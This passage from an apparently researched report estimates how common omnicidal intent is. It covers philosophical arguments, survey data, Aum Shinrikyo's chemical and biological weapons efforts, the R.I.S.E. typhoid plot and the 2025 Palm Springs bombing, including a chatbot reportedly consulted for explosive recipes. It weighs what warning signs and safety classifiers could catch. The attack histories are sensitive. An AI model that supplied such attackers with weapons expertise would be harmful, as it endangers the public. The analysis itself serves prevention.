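Philosophers had discussed a version of the red button for half a century before Mosher. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 as a problem for his own moral theory. Three years later, R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism by imagining a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Under that theory, the ruler seems to have a duty to do it. Smart took this as a reason to reject the theory, but efilists accept much the same conclusion.

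Knutsson (2017) replies that under traditional utilitarianism, which many of the critics prefer, it can also be right to kill everyone. Traditional utilitarians judge an act by total happiness minus total suffering. Suppose that humanity's future, if left alone, contains 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and that someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with new beings whose future contains 150 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. The net totals are 40 and 50, so a traditional utilitarian should favour the killing. A negative utilitarian compares only the suffering, 60 against 100, and should leave people alone. But if it were also possible to kill everyone without replacing them, suffering would fall to zero, and the negative utilitarian would choose that.

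Knutsson finds the traditional version harder to accept, because killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting an attacker who is about to kill. But most of the people who would die in Smart's story are neither in unbearable pain nor attacking anyone. Knutsson's main conclusion is only that the argument gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, and someone who thinks murdering everyone is always wrong can reject both.

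Utilitarians can also defend their theory by arguing that killing would seldom be the best available act in real life, because an attempt to kill everyone could easily fail and leave the survivors in misery. The Finnish philosopher Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead changes the theory so that it no longer requires the end of all sentient life. His version aims to reduce the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need for autonomy. When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, the theory does not immediately settle what to do and requires a fuller ethical analysis, according to the abstract reproduced in a forum post, *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*. Killing people who want to live creates this kind of conflict.

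None of these writers was looking for a way to kill anyone. Philosophers have cited the argument for about 70 years, and someone who asks an AI model whether it would be right to end the human race painlessly may well be a student writing an essay.

### Extinction for the planet's sake

Some environmentalists favour human extinction because of the damage people do to other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American activist Les Knight founded in 1991, asks only that people stop having children. The Church of Euthanasia, founded in Boston the following year, also wants a voluntary fall in population, but it promotes suicide as one of the means. This makes it dangerous to vulnerable people, though it doesn't call for murder.

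The Gaia Liberation Front describes humanity as a cancer on the biosphere and urges a lone individual or a small group to exterminate everyone. Torres considers it unrepresentative, citing it and some other radical environmentalists as rare exceptions among people who favour extinction, who generally don't advocate killing. The text is clear evidence that somebody has advocated omnicide in writing, but it doesn't show whether its writers would have acted or how many of them there were.

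### Surveys of the "Need for Chaos"

Surveys reach people who have never published a manifesto. The best-known questions on destruction come from the Need for Chaos scale, which the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed to measure a wish to destroy the established order and start afresh. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put seven of the scale's statements to 12,250 people in December 2018 and January 2019. About 5,000 lived in the United States, 5,100 in Britain, and a little over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia.

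Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A statistical method then grouped people with similar patterns of answers into four profiles. The table shows each profile's average ratings and its share of each country's sample. The statements are shortened.

| | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a kick out of natural disasters abroad | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
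| Fantasises about a disaster killing most of humanity so a small group can start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Thinks society ought to be burned down | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| Thinks "let them all burn" about institutions | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
| Wants to tear down social institutions and start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| Needs chaos to avoid boredom | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
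| Sometimes feels like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |
| **Share in the United States** | 69% | 10% | 17% | 5% |
| **Share in Britain** | 70% | 13% | 15% | 3% |
| **Share in Canada** | 66% | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| **Share in Australia** | 60% | 11% | 21% | 8% |

Together, the Rebuilders and the High Chaos group make up 15% to 19% of each sample, but the Rebuilders averaged 3.48 on the disaster fantasy, slightly on the side of disagreement. They were angry with institutions and had little interest in destruction for its own sake. In a passage that PsyPost (2022) quotes, the researchers write that a considerable fraction of these people seem to imagine rebuilding institutions without violence.

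The High Chaos group, 3% to 10% of each sample, agreed with the disaster fantasy, but in that fantasy some people survive. According to the theory behind the scale, people who feel pushed aside want chaos as a way to gain status. Status requires other people, which also suggests that most of this group want survivors.

More recent American figures come from Young and Arceneaux, who designed the 2025 YouGov survey that Asia Times described. They asked respondents about four of the statements, including the disaster fantasy, and report that fewer than 20% agreed strongly or somewhat with each. They don't give a separate figure for the fantasy. Twenty per cent of American adults would be more than 50 million people, and even a small fraction of that upper limit would far exceed the number who have ever tried to kill strangers on a large scale.

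People who score high on Need for Chaos don't always behave as their answers suggest, either. In *Mindset to gain?*, Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to choose between two deals affecting 6 million jobs. One would preserve 2 million jobs for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of preserving all 6 million and a two-in-three chance of preserving none. Half the respondents saw the same options described as jobs lost. Low scorers played safe when they read about gains and gambled when they read about losses, as people usually do. High scorers did the opposite, whereas someone who simply wanted destruction would presumably gamble both times. Fitz and colleagues conclude that the sentiments such people express can't be used to predict how they will respond.

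### Why careless answers swamp rare ones

Some respondents to these surveys also answer carelessly or as a joke. In the study by Arceneaux and colleagues, the Medium Chaos group tended to tick the middle of every scale, and its American and British members were more likely to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. The researchers mostly set this group aside. But a respondent who ticked "agree" for all seven statements would have landed in the High Chaos group, because agreement was always the destructive answer. Researchers later reversed the wording of two statements and found a similar spread of scores, so a habit of agreeing probably doesn't explain the whole group. The High Chaos share was also higher in Canada and Australia, where a different company ran the survey, and part of that gap could reflect who had signed up to answer.

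A few careless answers barely change the result when 40% of people support a policy, but they can greatly distort an estimate of a rare opinion. In one of their two studies, Fitz and colleagues included a question to check whether people were paying attention. They removed the 650 of 3,463 respondents (19%) who failed it, leaving 2,813.

Suppose those 2,813 people had also answered yes or no to the question "Do you want every human being dead?", and that one in a thousand, or about three people, truly did. Suppose also that the attention check had missed some careless respondents, so that 4% of the sample answered at random and half of those ticked "yes". They would add about 56 false "yes" answers.

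| | Number | Share of 2,813 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere "yes" | 3 | 0.1% |
| Careless "yes" | 56 | 2.0% |
| Total "yes" | 59 | 2.1% |

A newspaper could report that 2% of Americans want humanity dead, even though 19 out of 20 of the "yes" answers behind that figure were meaningless. If nobody wanted it, the survey would still record about 56 "yes" answers. Chance could easily move that number up or down by ten, so the researchers couldn't tell a true rate of one in a thousand from a true rate of zero. Without the attention check, the 650 people who failed it would have been counted too. If they had also answered at random, about 325 more people would have ticked "yes", raising the total to 11% of the full sample.

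A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but not remove the careless answers. Researchers could subtract them, but only if they knew the rate of carelessness almost exactly. In this example, if the true rate were 3.8% instead of 4%, the error would be as large as the group they were trying to measure. They could also ask the question twice, or include an absurd statement that no honest person would accept, and discard anyone whose answers looked suspicious. But a determined joker can answer consistently, and a few of them are enough to ruin an estimate this small.

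People who sincerely want everyone dead may also lie, since they have good reason to hide it. But their lies could lower the total far less than false "yes" answers could raise it. If all three sincere respondents had lied, the total would have fallen from 59 to 56, while the other 2,810 people could all have given a false "yes". Errors therefore tend to push the estimate upwards, even though it may miss the few people who matter most.

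There is no sound estimate of how common omnicidal intent is. No survey appears to have asked a representative sample about it directly, and the Need for Chaos items measure something else. Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million might help to destroy civilisation would be even harder to test. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a survey of a million people would be expected to include one such person. That person would have to answer honestly, and researchers would have to distinguish the answer from those of thousands of people who were careless or joking.

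## Groups that planned mass death: Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E.

Surveys can't identify the few people who sincerely want nearly everyone dead, but a few groups have revealed that aim by trying to carry it out. The best documented is Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of followers, property and trained scientists, and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. R.I.S.E., a much smaller group run by two teenage students, planned in 1972 to poison Chicago's water and wanted to replace humanity with a handful of its own members.

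### From yoga studio to final war

Shoko Asahara, whose birth name was Chizuo Matsumoto, started Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He was partly blind and had practised acupuncture, massage and Chinese medicine. As early as 1985 he predicted an apocalypse and told his followers that they could help avert it, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Later he taught that the apocalypse was inevitable and that only members would survive. In the final version of the doctrine, Aum had to hasten it by launching attacks.

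Bleek thinks the parliamentary election of February 1990 triggered this last change. Asahara and 24 other members ran, and the cult spent millions of dollars but won hardly any votes. The explanation is plausible, but the cult had already started killing people. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara, afraid of attention from the authorities, ordered members to burn the body in secret. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, members killed him. Later in 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. These crimes protected the cult from exposure and didn't require a belief in the end of the world.

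About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the murders and the later attacks. Bleek argues that each crime made the next one easier and leaving harder, because the members were now guilty too. They also had a religious justification. According to Corker's review of the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's book *Destroying the World to Save It*, the cult taught that a higher being who kills a lesser one is showing mercy. Nobody in Aum ranked higher than Asahara, so this teaching could excuse any murder he ordered. A search for hateful language could easily have missed this teaching, as it could miss efilist writing.

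Most Aum members took no part in the violence. The group grew from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, and it attracted people who felt that their lives lacked purpose and spirituality. Publishers Weekly's *Destroying the World to Save It*, another review of Lifton's book, describes the followers as mostly educated. Some worked in the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for.

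In Aum, roughly one member in a thousand knowingly carried out attacks, and the others supplied money and labour without having agreed to any attacks. This counts against Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument that all the members of a group would usually have to share the aim.

Lifton interviewed former members and found that almost all still felt fondness or reverence for Asahara after the subway attack. Most had been low in the hierarchy, so their accounts are better evidence about devotion than about what the inner circle wanted. Radicalisation Research's *Destroying the world to save It*, a note on Lifton's book, adds that he explains the affair mainly in psychological terms and says little about how the cult's history shaped its actions.

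### The weapons programmes

Aum controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Some of its projects were far-fetched. Members searched the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Its chemical and biological programmes were more serious. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

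Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the most detailed account of these programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They questioned former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had shown less interest in the biological work because it appeared to have failed. Bleek, who worked on the study in its early stages, draws on its findings.

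Between 1990 and 1993, Aum repeatedly released material that it hoped would spread botulinum toxin or anthrax, sometimes near Japan's parliament and two American naval bases. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Haste and secrecy both hampered the cult's work. Asahara restarted it apparently on a whim, and members went ahead with the first releases although their own tests had shown no effect. The cult also avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of being traced. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about, and did not resume the biological work in earnest until 1992.

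Asahara also seems to have valued loyalty over skill. He left the work to trusted insiders, and the man in charge of it wasn't trained as a microbiologist. Corker reports that the cult strangled or poisoned some members who had doubts, so a scientist had good reason not to tell Asahara that a project was failing. A capable AI model could have supplied expertise that the inner circle lacked, but it couldn't have made Asahara take advice.

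Bleek points out that if the cult had solved any one of its technical problems, it would still have faced several others. He finds this only partly reassuring, since he blames the failure as much on Aum's bungling as on the difficulty of the task. A better-run group might get further, but we can't tell how much further from a single case.

The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 members released it in a residential area of Matsumoto and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. That attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who ran the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau at the time. Older accounts give between 11 and 13 deaths. Lifton thought that a better-made gas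 could have killed thousands or even hundreds of thousands of people. Hundreds of thousands of deaths would have been unprecedented in terrorism, but still only about 0.01% of the people then alive.

### Did Aum want everyone dead?

If the apocalypse had spared only Aum's 10,000 or so Japanese members, fewer than two in a million of the world's roughly 5.7 billion people would have survived, so a plan to bring it about counts as omnicidal. Kallenborn and Ackerman call beliefs of this type "cathartic utopianism". Aum's leaders expected survivors, as do believers who think a chosen few will rebuild the world. Other believers accept that every living body will die and trust that something immortal will remain.

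Corker concludes from Lifton's book that Aum lacked only the means to commit genocide. Other groups had believed in a coming Armageddon, but Aum was the first to make a concerted attempt to start it.

The attacks that killed people fit this doctrine less well. The casualties at Matsumoto included a judge who was hearing a civil case about Aum. The subway attack came two days before a planned police raid, and the cult apparently meant it as a diversion. Neither fact rules out a larger aim, because a group hoping to bring about the end of the world would first need to survive its lawsuits and the police. But both attacks also had the same motive as the early murders. By the end, Asahara was at least preaching omnicide, though some followers may have obeyed him mainly to protect him or themselves.

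Belief in Asahara also didn't lead all his followers to violence. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022), a page by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), lists several successor groups that are still active. The authorities renewed their surveillance of these groups for the seventh time in January 2021, but none is known to have attempted another mass killing.

### What people noticed about Aum

Neighbours, lawyers and police officers had noticed a good deal before the subway attack.

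| When | What came to light | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1989 | Sakamoto and his family disappeared, and an Aum follower later tipped off the police | Made no arrests |
| Autumn 1990 | Aum leaders had bought land by fraud | Arrested three of them, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there |
| 1993 | Neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building | Took samples, but left them untested until after the subway attack |
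| April 1994 | Lawyers who opposed the cult reported that Asahara's sermons mentioned sarin | Did not follow up, according to the lawyers |
| June to August 1994 | The Matsumoto casualties included the judge, and an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin | Concentrated at first on a local resident |
| About August 1994 | An Aum newsletter from before the Matsumoto attack mentioned sarin | Recognised at national level how dangerous Aum was |
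| September to November 1994 | Fumes had killed plants near an Aum site in Yamanashi | Tested the soil and found traces of sarin on 16 November |
| February 1995 | Members abducted a Tokyo notary official, Kiyoshi Kariya, who died | Set a raid for 22 March |

The police didn't connect the evidence until the summer of 1994. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that when he took up his post in September 1993, "we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization". Japan's prefectural forces worked separately and shared little information. The Kanagawa police were investigating Sakamoto's disappearance and found the newsletter, while the Nagano police were investigating the Matsumoto attack. Aum had also been a legally recognised religion since August 1989, which probably made officers more cautious.

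The police had laboratory evidence from 16 November 1994 but took no action for four months. The national police agency wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, but only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, because the police knew of no Aum crime in the capital. Kariya's abduction finally gave the Tokyo police a case. A raid on a nerve gas plant would also have endangered officers, who needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. The Kobe earthquake in January 1995 added to the delay. When the police set a date, the cult may have heard about it from one of six followers who served in the Tokyo force.

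The reviewer of Kakimi's book, a former tabloid reporter, wishes that the police had raided Aum in November. But the cult attacked the subway in March, when it apparently expected a raid, and it might have done the same in November. It responded to the 1990 arrests, however, by dismantling its facilities. Bleek argues that the lack of consequences for early crimes emboldened Aum, and that a firm response to smaller offences may prevent larger ones. The 1990 arrests partly support his argument, but the cult started again afterwards.

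Foreign governments did worse than the Japanese police. The survey *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998, revised 2001) reports that American intelligence agencies were completely unaware of Aum's activities. The cult was fiercely anti-American and repeatedly accused the United States of attacking it with chemical and biological weapons, but neither the CIA nor the FBI seems to have thought watching such groups was its job. Carus also found no evidence that the Japanese authorities knew of Aum's interest in biological weapons before the subway attack.

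Most of these signs were physical and local, such as a smell, dead plants or a missing family. A company that saw only what members typed into an AI model would have missed them. It might have seen members mention sarin, but Aum claimed to be the victim of gas attacks, so a reviewer could have thought the members were afraid of being attacked.

### R.I.S.E.

Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwander, 19, were students at Chicago City College. Schwander kept a six-page manifesto in a binder in his apartment. According to a case study quoted at length in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013), it argued that people were destroying themselves and the planet, and that the environment could survive only if all but a select few people died. He imagined eight couples repopulating the Earth. An informant told police that the "E" in R.I.S.E. stood for "Extermination". The group's stated aim was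 closer to killing every human being than anything in Aum's doctrine.

Edward Hanrahan, the state's attorney who announced the charges, gave a different account of the motive. He called R.I.S.E. a white racist organisation whose members meant to found a new master race. Carus repeats this description but elsewhere in the same survey calls the group "quasi-Green", and Kallenborn and Ackerman class it as radical environmentalist. The manifesto fits the environmental explanation better, since the quoted summary says that the chosen few would share a view of how to solve the world's problems and doesn't mention race. It was hard to establish what the two founders believed, even though they were under arrest and witnesses were willing to talk.

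R.I.S.E. lasted about two months. Pera and Schwander founded it in mid-November 1971, and by January it had seven or eight members. Two of the new recruits had already accepted injections that were supposed to protect them from typhoid. They went to the police on 16 January 1972, apparently alarmed by what the founders intended. The police put a heavy guard on the city's two main water treatment plants and arrested Pera and Schwander two days later.

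Tests apparently confirmed that the pair had typhoid bacteria at the college laboratory and in Schwander's apartment. Police believed they were within days of contaminating the water. Koerner notes that the press has tended to describe them as incompetent, but according to the case study, their cultures may have been capable of grave harm. Nobody has shown how many people they could have made ill. But the plan Hanrahan described covered water plants in the Midwest, so nearly all of humanity would have survived even if it had succeeded.

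The two men skipped bail and fled to Cuba in May 1972. Pera came back in late 1974, gave himself up and received five years' probation. A Cuban court sentenced Schwander to six years for "counterrevolutionary activities", and Carus could not establish what happened to him afterwards.

Several people had seen something odd before the recruits spoke up:

- **Hospital staff.** Pera volunteered in a hospital laboratory to learn more biology. Staff discovered that he was growing cultures unrelated to their research, destroyed the cultures and made him leave.
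- **The college.** Pera, a mediocre student, had dropped every course except biology, which gave him access to the college laboratory.
- **The police.** They had arrested Schwander three times in five months, for theft, sexual delinquency and burglary. The last arrest was on 13 January, three days before the recruits came forward.

The police don't seem to have known about the plot before 16 January, and they acted within two days of learning of it. Nothing in Carus's account suggests that the hospital warned the police or the college. Hospital staff had caught a student breaking laboratory rules, but they had not discovered a plan to kill millions. An identity check would have confirmed only that Pera was a student with a place in a college laboratory.

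The R.I.S.E. case is evidence that a group plot is hard to hide. Its founders told people who had barely joined about their plan for mass murder. Aum limited knowledge of its plans to about a dozen insiders, most of whom had committed serious crimes, and it had killed a man for trying to leave. A group's size may matter less to secrecy than how many members know the plan and what happens to those who want to leave.

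### What so few cases can show

Known groups are those that acted or were caught. Carus, whose survey is the broadest of its time, investigated more than 270 alleged cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century and confirmed 180 that didn't involve governments. Many of these were hoaxes or empty threats, and he could link only 27 to terrorists. At least 43 of the 180 involved one person, 19 involved two to four, and only three involved five or more. In the other 115, he couldn't tell how many people took part. About 82% of the cases were in North America, nearly all of them in the United States. This may partly reflect where he looked, since he relied heavily on press reports, including many from American regional newspapers.

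Carus concludes that biological weapons programmes are easy to hide. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, deliberately contaminated restaurant salad bars and caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Public health investigators failed to find the cause, and a state official blamed unhygienic restaurant workers. Credible evidence of an attack emerged only a year later, when the group fell apart and former members talked to the police. If the group had stayed together, the outbreak might still be considered an accident.

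The record could therefore be missing groups that gave up, failed without anyone noticing, or caused harm that passed for an accident. Killing most of humanity would not have gone unnoticed, so the record is good evidence that no group has succeeded, but it doesn't reliably show how many have tried.

Suppose that exactly two omnicidal groups came to light over some period. Dividing two by the share of such groups that ever come to light gives an estimate of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how many groups are never found. The number of known groups also depends on chance, because the same conditions could have produced one known group or five. The last column gives a 95% interval for the average number of groups expected in a period of that length, assuming that they arise independently.

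| Share of groups that come to light | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.2 to 7 |
| One in five | 10 | 1 to 36 |
| One in twenty | 40 | 5 to 144 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

Groups missing from the record may also have differed from the known ones. Insiders exposed R.I.S.E. and the Rajneeshees, but a group that nobody betrayed would be less likely to appear in the record, so the known cases may make informers look like a better safeguard than they are. Incompetent groups may also be overrepresented, because careless people are easier to catch.

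Experts have tried to predict which groups would use biological weapons. Carus describes a list by the terrorism researcher Jeffrey Simon, who suggested looking for groups with no clearly defined supporters to offend, a history of attacks with many casualties, some sophistication in weapons or tactics, and a willingness to take risks. R.I.S.E. had no history of attacks, and as far as outsiders knew, Aum had none before Matsumoto. A list from the North Atlantic Assembly included entire categories, such as groups opposed to Western society in general. Carus considers it too broad to identify likely users, partly because it includes groups not known to have considered biological weapons.

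Public threats are also a poor guide to who has a biological agent. Carus found that people who claimed to have one almost never had it, and found only one clear case in which people who had an agent announced it. Pera and Schwander told their recruits about their plan but made no public threat.

Aum's warning signs are also hard to use without knowing how common they are. Many religious groups have angry former members, lawsuits and neighbours who complain, and nobody appears to have counted how many of those groups never hurt anyone. Traces of sarin in the soil were stronger evidence, but the police found them only because they had already begun to suspect Aum.

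## Lone attackers and the Palm Springs bombing

Neighbours smelled fumes from one of Aum's buildings, and two recruits reported R.I.S.E. to the police. When someone acts alone, or nearly alone, fewer people are in a position to notice or report them. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, California, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. Hernandez (2025) reported in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* that the FBI called the bombing terrorism and that its Los Angeles chief, Akil Davis, said the bureau had not come across Bartkus before.

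### Motive and target

Bartkus left a website with a manifesto and a 30-minute recording, which his father told reporters was authentic. In the recording he said "I'm angry that I exist" and complained that nobody had got his consent. He called himself "anti-life" and described IVF as the "epitome of pro-life ideology". The manifesto is more doctrinal. According to The Intercept, which reviewed a copy, Bartkus wrote that dying earlier, preferably peacefully, spares a person future suffering and spares other creatures the suffering that person would cause. He looked forward to "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". He also wrote that he had borderline personality disorder.

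The bomber's efilism is hard to separate from any wish to die. The Justice Department calls the attack a suicide bombing and attributes it to his ideology. But *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reported in early June that investigators had not said whether he meant to kill himself. If he did, efilism may have persuaded him to want to die, or it may have given him a reason for a wish he already had.

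The attack did little to serve a doctrine about all life. The clinic's director told Tucker, Johnson and Richer (2025), in *The suspect in an attack on a California fertility clinic*, that it was closed for the weekend and had no patients that day. The blast gutted the offices, but the clinic kept its laboratory and embryos at another site, and it reopened elsewhere about two weeks later. Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, write in Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence* that Bartkus thought IVF was morally wrong and that bombing a clinic would prevent future suffering. The attack failed at that narrower aim too. By early June, investigators had not explained why he picked this clinic.

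Bartkus thought life should end and was willing to use violence, but no public evidence shows that he planned to kill everyone. He is therefore a doubtful example of omnicidal intent, although few attackers have argued for extinction so explicitly in writing. He used an ordinary bomb, so a safety classifier that covered only biology would have missed him.

### The accomplice and the chatbot

Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, 32, with providing material support to terrorists, accusing him of sending Bartkus materials for explosives. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Park stayed with Bartkus from 25 January to 8 February 2025, and the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, and Poland sent him back. KIRO 7 (2025) reports that he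 died in federal custody that June, so the allegations never went to trial.

An affidavit filed with the charge cites AI chat application records showing that, three days before Park arrived, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. Accounts of the chatbot's role differ. The Justice Department mentions only Bartkus's research. A New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reports that prosecutors said both men consulted a chatbot and that it helped them devise recipes. The database's *Incident 1104* also lists both men as users but does not name the chatbot.

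Nobody has shown how much the chatbot helped. Its answers might have improved the bomb or contained nothing new to Bartkus. Both men had apparently started without a chatbot. Good Morning America describes videos, apparently posted by Bartkus, that go back at least six years and seem to show tests of homemade explosives. According to the complaint, Park had been buying materials since October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

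A company could reasonably have refused the questions or reviewed the account. Reporting him to the police would have been a harder decision. He asked almost four months before the attack, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he told the chatbot about a clinic or a date, so his case probably would not have met OpenAI's requirement that harm be imminent. This difficulty became a public controversy after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

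### Nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations." Mary Ellen O'Toole, a retired FBI profiler quoted in FEDagent's *FBI*, explains the term as a preoccupation with themes such as violence, hopelessness, loneliness or the end of the world. Many depressed people who never hurt anyone would fit that description.

The FBI's formal category, nihilistic violent extremism, is narrower. The researcher Jacob Ware told Lawfare that the term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of a Wisconsin teenager accused of killing his parents and plotting to assassinate President Trump. The category covers people who commit crimes "in furtherance of political, social, or religious goals" that come mainly from hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. A person can meet this definition without wanting everyone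 dead.

In *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, Clifford (2026) lists the main networks the FBI has placed in this category. The best known is 764, whose members befriend children online and blackmail them into producing sexual images or harming themselves. Others are No Lives Matter, Maniacs Murder Cult and the True Crime Community, whose fringe celebrates mass killers. Many participants meet in a wider set of online groups called "The Com".

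The published case numbers count several different things.

| When | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | FBI investigations into 764 | More than 250 |
| September 2025 | All FBI domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk" of them in this category | 1,700 |
| Later in 2025 | FBI cases involving 764 | More than 300 |
| November 2026 | All pending FBI cases in this category | More than 1,474 |

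The first figure comes from ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). The second comes from the FBI director, Kash Patel, whom PolitiFact quotes, and the third from the Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year*. Patel also announced a rise of almost 500% in arrests during 2025. The latest figure, in IANS's *US* (2026), comes from congressional testimony by the FBI's deputy director, who said cases had risen by about 85% during the year, which implies roughly 800 cases before the rise.

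More investigations don't necessarily mean more attacks. *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026), by PERIL, an American research lab that tracks extremism, counts violent plots and attacks, including plots that the authorities stopped. It recorded 36 worldwide in 2025 and 69 in 2026 up to 16 November. In the United States the number rose only from 15 to 16, while the FBI's caseload rose sharply. Much of that caseload presumably concerns the exploitation of children, and some of the growth may reflect a new label and a new specialist unit.

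*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (ISD, 2026) links 16 of the year's incidents, or 22%, to what ISD calls subcultures of nihilistic violence. ISD could not establish the motive in about half of all the incidents in the review. PERIL reaches a similar total with a different definition. ISD defines nihilistic violence as violence without an ideology, while PERIL includes people with an ideology if they would act whether or not doing so brought about political change.

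### Does the category group unlike things?

Clifford calls the term an oxymoron because a nihilist sees no purpose in anything, while the FBI's definition requires a goal. He also argues that people who meet in the same online spaces don't necessarily pose the same kind of threat. Members of 764 seem to want sexual gratification, status and violence as entertainment, and to have no larger cause. The FBI has itself warned that some people in these networks have no ideological motive. No Lives Matter, by contrast, repudiated 764 in 2024 for straying from neo-Nazi accelerationism, the belief that violence should hasten society's collapse so that white supremacists can rebuild it.

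PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) gives some support to this criticism. Of 214 incidents, 47 had links to the true crime community, 120 to online groups that share footage of real deaths, and 21 to both.

| Share of incidents involving | True crime links | Gore links |
|---|---|---|
| A school as target | 64% | 18% |
| Sexual extortion | 13% | 52% |
| Coerced self-harm | 9% | 54% |
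| A perpetrator under 18 | 53% | 50% |

The people in both sets of incidents were similarly young, but one set was mostly attacks on schools and the other was mostly abuse, much of it online. The 21 incidents with both links still matter because they accounted for 28% of all deaths. A classifier trained on the whole category would learn from very different conversations, few of them about human extinction.

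Whether any of these networks wants everyone dead is disputed. Baumgartner thinks No Lives Matter seeks total annihilation and, unlike other accelerationists, has no plan for a racially pure society afterwards. If Clifford is right, the group needs survivors. Misanthropic language isn't enough to show that someone wants everyone dead. A 15-year-old who killed two people at a Wisconsin school in December 2024 had described humanity as "filth", but her manifesto dealt almost entirely with personal and emotional reasons for the attack.

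Bartkus apparently called nihilists "sociopathic" in his online posts, which the ISD analysts cite as another reason not to apply the label to an efilist. They also object that hatred of society could describe most extremists, from jihadists to white supremacists, and that requiring a political or social goal excludes many killers who have none. Klippenstein, in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, calls the label a euphemism that lets the Trump administration shift attention away from right-wing violence.

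### Who heard about attacks beforehand

The Palm Springs police chief said that people in chat rooms "had to have known" about Bartkus and should have told the police. Bartkus's family knew about the experiments in the garage and raised no concerns with officials. YouTube removed his channels only after the bombing. Threat assessors use the term "leakage" when an attacker discloses violent intent to others. None of this evidence establishes that Bartkus told anyone about the clinic, and videos of explosions are weaker evidence of intent than a stated plan.

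Studies of past attackers find that leakage is common. The US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks in their 2002 Safe School Initiative, using official records and interviews with ten of the attackers. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) used public sources to study 119 lone-actor terrorists. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) used law enforcement files for an FBI study of pre-attack behaviour. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) coded public records on people who carried out public mass shootings.

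| Study | Attackers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe School Initiative | 37 US school attacks, 1974–2000 | At least one other person knew about the idea or plan | 81% of attacks |
| Gill and colleagues | 119 lone-actor terrorists in the US and Europe | The attacker told family or friends of the intent | 64% |
| Silver and colleagues | 63 US active shooters, 2000–2013 | The shooter revealed clues to a third party that might signal intent | 56% |
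| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | The shooter communicated an intent to do harm | 46% |

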